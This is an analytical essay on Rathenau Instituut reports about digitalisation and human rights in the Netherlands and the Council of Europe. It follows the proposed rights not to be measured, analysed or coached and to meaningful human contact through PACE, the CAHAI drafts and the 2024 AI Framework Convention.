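The institute published the report on 9 February 2017, and on 22 February a House committee asked for the cabinet's response, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2017). In March 2018 the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, responded to both the report and the institute's study for the Council of Europe in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2018).

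The cabinet agreed that digitisation put public values under pressure. It promised the working group and more public dialogue, and said it would ask the WRR for advice on AI and public values. It also planned to raise the privacy regulator's budget by €5 million in 2018 and €7 million from 2019, which would nearly double it. This was its most concrete promise, though privacy was already one of the best-protected values.

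Ollongren questioned whether the law was unprepared for big data, robots and AI. The cabinet argued that human rights apply online as well as offline, and that their wording is open enough for judges and lawmakers to apply them to new technology. It wanted legal research before considering any changes.

The Rathenau Instituut's own progress review, *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018), covered the eighteen months up to June 2018 and found the gaps "partially covered". The working group existed, the cabinet had a national digitalisation strategy, and several supervisors had wider mandates or more money. The government had moved on to measures on privacy and security, but it was mostly commissioning research on disinformation and the transparency of algorithms. Facial recognition was hardly on the policy agenda, although it was already in wide use. Companies showed little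 initiative. In 2019 the institute's message to parliament, *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering*, added that ethical codes were not enough without legislation and stronger supervision.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a profiling system the Dutch government used to look for likely fraudsters, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. As the cabinet had argued, an existing human right was enough to stop a new technology, but civil rights groups had to sue because no regulator had stopped it first. In the far worse childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that used nationality as an indicator. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority for discrimination later that year, long after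 the damage was done. These cases seem to support the institute's warning about weak oversight of equal treatment more than the cabinet's confidence.

A warning can be good without influencing policy. Of the five recommendations, the working group has the clearest link to the report. Ollongren announced it in the official response and asked it to work out the vision that the institute had requested. The request to the WRR is also in that response, and the council delivered its advice in 2021.

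Other changes have competing explanations. The privacy regulator had gained heavier fining powers in January 2016, before *Urgent Upgrade* appeared, and the new European regulation gave the cabinet a separate reason to spend more on supervision. In the 2018 follow-up, Kool and colleagues wrote that government and many others had "started to act on the message" of their report, but they also attributed much of the policy to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and suspected Russian interference in the American election. In June 2018 two members of parliament called for a values-driven approach to digitalisation in the *Motie van de leden Van Dam en Van der Molen* (2018), but by then several advisory councils were using the same language. The permanent committee for digital affairs that the House set up in 2021 resembles the institute's fifth recommendation, but the House acted on the advice of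 a temporary committee of its own members.

### Technological citizenship

Much of the advice in both reports depends on the public learning new skills and joining the debate. Van Est had worked out what this requires in his own article, *Technologisch burgerschap als dé democratische uitdaging van de eenentwintigste eeuw* (van Est, 2016), which called technological citizenship the democratic challenge of the century. Citizens of a democracy claim rights and duties, lay them down in law and put them into practice, and he thought all three processes were defective when it came to technology. He wanted both political institutions and the school curriculum to change.

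*Urgent Upgrade* adopted the idea of technological citizenship, which means that people understand how technology affects their lives, can decide which technologies to use or refuse, and take part in political decisions about them. The follow-up cautioned that self-reliance has limits. The National Ombudsman, among others, had warned that digital government must not shut people out, and several public bodies wanted to keep offline channels open.

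*Valuable digitalization* (van Est, de Bakker and colleagues, 2019) sets out ten perspectives from local administrators on socially responsible digitalisation. Municipalities' choices in this area affect local democracy, work, social life and the physical environment. The *Rathenau Manifesto* (Rathenau Instituut, 2020) proposes ten design requirements for a society with immersive technology, such as virtual reality, augmented reality and computers that people talk to. In 2018, the institute had found this subject missing from the policy agenda.

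*Technological citizenship in times of digitization* (Gardenier, van Est and Royakkers, 2024) gives the fullest account of technological citizenship. It applies a different political theory to each of three spheres of life. It applies liberalism, which values the freedom to live as one chooses, to the private sphere, communitarianism, which stresses what people owe their communities, to the social sphere, and republicanism, which expects citizens to take part in government, to the public sphere. In every sphere, citizens need "empowerment", the ability to use the opportunities of technology, and "resilience", the ability to recognise and deal with its risks.

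People can respond to a problem in one sphere by acting in another. For example, replacing a smartphone with a basic phone is a private choice that may help change social norms. Dutch broadcasters, libraries and museums have formed the PublicSpaces community to become less dependent on commercial platforms. The state should protect digital rights, support digital literacy and give citizens ways to contest its decisions. It could also ban employers from requiring staff to be reachable outside working hours, because staff can't switch off their phones if their employer expects them to answer.

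Gardenier and colleagues' political example is a law that allowed the Dutch intelligence services to intercept internet traffic in bulk. Five students forced a referendum on it in March 2018. More voters opposed the law than supported it, but the government kept it with some adjustments. Parliament abolished this kind of referendum a few months later, so the example shows both what citizens can achieve and how much they depend on the state for the means to achieve it.

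The institute has since turned to young people. In Waag Futurelab's *Technological citizenship*, a 2023 project with the institute and two other organisations, young people often saw technology as something that happened to them, and became more involved when they could influence it. EPTA's *Technological Citizenship* describes a further Rathenau project, running from April 2025 to December 2026, on how to develop technological citizenship in young people and how to tell whether it is developing.

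## Human rights in the robot age: two proposed rights and what became of them

While finishing *Urgent Upgrade* for the Dutch parliament, van Est and Linda Kool were also working on a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). PACE is made up of national parliamentarians from across the continent and can make recommendations but not laws. In 2015 its committee on culture, science, education and media began an inquiry into converging technologies, with the French socialist Jean-Yves Le Déaut as rapporteur. PACE commissioned and paid for a background study from the Rathenau Instituut. Van Est and his colleague Joost Gerritsen wrote it with Kool's help. Van Est presented a draft to the committee in December 2016, according to Le Déaut's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017).

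Van Est and Gerritsen (2017), in *Human rights in the robot age*, chose six technologies: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches, AI that sorts people into groups, AI in the courts, and virtual and augmented reality. An e-coach is an app or device that measures a person's behaviour and uses the data to steer it, for instance towards more exercise. For each technology they asked how it might strengthen or weaken rights that Europeans already have, mostly under the European Convention on Human Rights. These included privacy, dignity, property, free expression, equal treatment and a fair trial. Often the same technology could do both. Software may help a judge handle simple cases faster, but it may also have a bias that neither the judge nor the defendant can detect. They relied on documents from international organisations and on other people's research, so the report identifies where legal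 problems may arise but does not measure how common they are.

### The gap outside the body

Their model was the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. PACE had called for such a treaty in 1991, when genetics was advancing quickly. The convention requires informed consent, and its second article puts the welfare of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science". In 2014, the Rathenau Instituut had asked the Dutch government to reconsider ratifying it.

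Van Est and Gerritsen argued that this treaty, like most of the bioethical debate, deals with technology inside the body. Such technology belongs to the first of the two trends in *Making Perfect Life*, in which biology becomes technology. Few people had considered what the opposite trend means for human rights. The convention covers a brain implant but not a wristband that tracks its wearer's sleep and signals when to go to bed, though the wristband may also change how a person lives.

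They also thought governments had the wrong default. Each new camera or tracking system is debated separately, and national security or economic interests usually win, so privacy shrinks a little each time without anyone deciding how much to give up overall. In their view, the Oviedo Convention proves that states can set the default in favour of the individual.

As the authors knew, some law already applied outside the body. The Council of Europe has had a data protection treaty, Convention 108, since 1981. But data protection law usually applies only when someone can identify the person behind the data, and a company that fully complies may still use data in ways that intrude on people's private lives. The precedent, the Oviedo Convention, is a bigger weakness. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed it, so it is only moderate evidence of what governments will accept.

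### The right to not be measured, analysed or coached

Van Est and Gerritsen describe the business of big data as a three-step chain in which companies collect data, analyse it and apply the results. The chain is much the same as the loop in *Urgent Upgrade*, and its steps match the three verbs in the first proposed right, which are measure, analyse and coach. For example, a wristband measures how someone sleeps, software analyses the pattern, and an app coaches the wearer to change it.

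The right would extend the right to privacy, in particular the "right to be let alone" that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis formulated in 1890. The main reason for it is that people can no longer avoid being tracked. When Dutch consumers worried about shops that tracked them through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, two members of the government replied that people could turn off their phones. To van Est and Gerritsen, this sounded as if the government thought tracking people was a right that mattered more than privacy. Turning off a phone also doesn't help against a camera. They cite researchers at Georgetown University who found that half of all American adults were in police face-recognition databases.

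E-coaches are a harder case, because people buy them to gain control over their lives, and some succeed. But other parties also have an interest in the device. An employer may press staff to wear one, and in 2016 the Dutch privacy regulator ruled against employers who used wearables to see health data such as how their employees slept. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained that the running app Runkeeper passed data to third parties even when nobody was using it. The developer also decides what counts as good advice, so a device meant for self-control may give someone else control over the user.

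The best argument in *Human Rights in the Robot Age* concerns experiments. Websites constantly show different versions of a page to different users to see which makes them stay longer or buy more. A psychologist experimenting on people has to follow a code of ethics, which generally means getting their consent, and in the Netherlands the subjects can file a complaint. Van Est and Gerritsen saw no reason why people should have less protection when the experimenter is a company. They asked the Council of Europe to clarify whether such companies should follow the same codes, and suggested "fair persuasion principles" that would require companies to disclose the methods they use to influence people.

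Taken literally, though, a right not to be measured would rule out censuses and speed cameras. The authors acknowledge that states need information to make policy, but they do not say what the limits of the right would be.

### The right to meaningful human contact

The second right grew out of the demand for meaningful human control over weapons. Van Est and Gerritsen accepted that some factories can run without people, but they thought that in raising children or looking after the elderly, contact with a person matters in itself, not just as a check on the machine.

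They linked this to the right to respect for family life, which they understood as a right to form and develop relationships with other people. This is slightly odd, because the European Court of Human Rights has generally treated relationships outside the family as part of private life, and a patient's contact with a nurse would seem to belong there. The difference is small, since both rights are in the same article of the European Convention.

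A care robot can increase or reduce human contact. The Dutch robot Alice asks elderly people whether they have been in touch with their family lately. Several studies of the robot seal Paro suggest that it improves nursing-home residents' mood and gets them talking to each other. But a confused resident may mistake a social robot for a grandchild and lose interest in real visitors. Robots can also pressure patients. If a patient refuses to take a pill, someone must have decided beforehand how hard the robot should insist.

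"Human rights in the robot age" cites Sharon Shalev's work on solitary confinement, which deprives prisoners of nearly all meaningful social interaction, to show that people need human contact. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a care-home resident with a robot may still have neighbours and visitors. Arguments about care robots are more relevant. The computer scientists Noel and Amanda Sharkey doubt that a robot can make up for missing human company, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh would leave routine care to robots and emotional or intimate care to people. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had also warned in January 2017 that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care.

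To respect the first right, a company or government has to stop doing something, whereas the second, the right to human contact, requires a person to be present. In a care home that is short of staff, that right is worth little unless someone has a duty to pay for a nurse.

### New rights or a clarification?

The institute's director, Melanie Peters, wrote in the preface that "we" argue for two novel human rights. Van Est and Gerritsen were more cautious in the chapter, where they proposed two "potential" rights and put the word "novel" in quotation marks. In their formal recommendations, they asked only that the Council of Europe "clarify" to what extent the existing rights to privacy and family life imply the new ones. On privacy, they also asked for a right to stay anonymous in a world where online and offline life have merged, and they left open whether it should be an independent right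 or a clarification of an old one.

Filling a gap in the law requires governments to agree on something new, whereas a court or committee can spell out a protection that already exists. *Human rights in the robot age* asked for both, which made it easy for governments to choose the less demanding option.

*Human rights in the robot age* mainly recommended that PACE should call for a new convention on robot ethics or, preferably, on human rights in the robot age. The convention would do for the internet, robots and AI what the Oviedo Convention had done for biomedicine.

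### What PACE and the governments did

On 28 April 2017, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) unanimously adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Paragraph 9.4 proposes "the recognition of new rights". The first would allow people to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach". The second would allow elderly and disabled people who receive care to choose a human being rather than a robot.

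PACE kept both rights and called them new without qualification. But it narrowed the second, which no longer covered children or anyone outside care, and asked for guidelines on these rights rather than the convention van Est and Gerritsen had wanted. Both changes were already in the draft that Le Déaut submitted, so they did not result from debate in the full assembly. The assembly strengthened the text elsewhere by adding that the creators, owners and managers of an AI system remain accountable for human rights violations even if no human ordered the harmful act. This partly answers a question that van Est's writing on military robots had left open.

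The decision lay with the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. Its reply, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (October 2017), agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation but neither accepted nor rejected the new rights. It mostly listed work already under way. The Council of Europe was modernising Convention 108, had guidelines on big data, and was planning further work on bioethics. The ministers had "noted" the proposals on private life, profiling and tracking, and thought that existing activities would deal with some of them. They invited their human rights committee to consider PACE's concerns about older people when it reviewed an earlier recommendation in 2018.

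The modernised Convention 108 gives people a right to have their views considered before a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, and a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing. These rights help people who have been analysed by a system, but they do much less for people who are being coached by an app, because a nudge is usually not a decision.

### The 2021 drafts

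The two rights reappeared in March 2021, when the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI (CAHAI) was working out what a legal framework might contain. One of its drafting groups collected ideas in *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021), an internal document that nobody adopted. It included a right to human contact, based on a Belgian proposal, which would let everyone deal with a human being rather than an AI system unless there were overriding reasons against it. The alternative was PACE's narrower wording on care. Under the heading of autonomy, the document proposed a right to opt out of manipulation, profiling and prediction by AI, even where no personal data were involved, with PACE's sentence about the "coach" as an alternative. It credits PACE with suggesting both a right not to be manipulated and a right to human contact.

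The delegates' comments in the footnotes show why the proposals ran into trouble:

- **Estonia** did not see how anyone could have a right to human contact as such, and asked what it would rest on. It considered the version limited to care "far better", because it was specific enough to apply in practice. It wanted legal wording in place of the "coach".
- **Canada** found the right to opt out of profiling extremely broad and perhaps not always feasible. It wanted the group to check first whether existing rights or ordinary laws could achieve the same aim, because unclear new rights might undermine the law that already applied.
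- **Luxembourg** asked whether people would have a right to a non-personalised version of Amazon or of their newspaper. It also questioned why the care version singled out elderly and disabled people when children, for example, are vulnerable too.
- **Russia**, then still a member of the Council, called the opt-out excessive. Even the modernised Convention 108 contains no general right to escape data processing, and it lets other legitimate interests prevail.

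Within the group, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, was less wary. It wanted both to reinterpret existing rights for AI and to add new ones where those fall short. But Estonia and Luxembourg had rightly pointed out that the broad version of the right to human contact was too vague to enforce, and that the narrow version left out people with an equally good claim to it.

### The treaty

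The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. It contains neither of the two rights. The Council of Europe (2024) ruled them out in principle, writing in the accompanying explanatory report that "no provision of this Framework Convention is intended to create new human rights". The treaty is meant to make states apply their existing obligations to AI.

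Some of van Est's concerns appear there in a weaker form. Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. In their commentary, the drafters write that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", and that nobody should make AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with dignity. They also want people to have control over how AI affects their lives. Article 15 says that states should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These provisions do not give patients a right to a human nurse or shoppers a right not to be tracked.

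Van Est and Gerritsen got a convention on human rights and AI seven years after they asked for one, but their influence on it is hard to demonstrate. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the PACE texts that the negotiators took into account in particular. All of them date from 2020, and Recommendation 2102 is not among them.

The treaty is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state. Each party may also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply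 the treaty's principles to them directly, while the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. This choice matters especially for the first right, because companies do much of the measuring and coaching.

### Are new rights needed?

The case for interpreting old rights is that they are broad, already binding and, as the SyRI ruling showed, sometimes sufficient. A new right takes years to negotiate and, as Canada's delegate feared, may suggest that the old one never covered the problem. The case for new rights is that courts usually act late, after someone has found out about the harm and can afford to sue, and people who do not know that a website is steering them will not sue.

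For the first right, ordinary legislation has filled part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. Luxembourg's question about Amazon now has an answer, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. The idea was therefore more practical than it sounded in 2021, but a regulation achieved it rather than a new human right. These laws also apply only in the EU, and legislators can weaken a regulation much more easily than a human right.

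The second right would add more to existing law, which rarely guarantees people a human instead of a machine. In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues for a similar right. He starts from the right to avoid fully automated decisions, which protects people against bias and arbitrary treatment, but also against the indignity of having a machine decide their fate. Much of this reasoning also applies when there is no formal decision, for example when a patient wants a human nurse or a pupil a human tutor. The AI Act already requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Shany argues that knowing this may be meaningless if they cannot then ask for a human.

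He acknowledges limits. Many people prefer machines, a preference is not automatically a right, and people don't need a human to recommend a film. A new human right requires a moral case, a practical problem and broad political support, and Shany thinks the political support is still missing. The practical problem has grown since 2017. Van Est and Gerritsen were thinking mainly of care robots, which are still uncommon, but chatbots now have long and intimate conversations with millions of people.

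If the right needs a list of situations important enough to qualify, as Shany believes, then Estonia's delegate was correct to prefer the specific version, and Luxembourg's was correct that the list was too short. Legislators have begun such a list, unexpectedly, with financial services. Since June 2026, EU consumer law has let people who buy these services online ask for a human being when the seller uses a chatbot, but EU law gives care home residents no such right.
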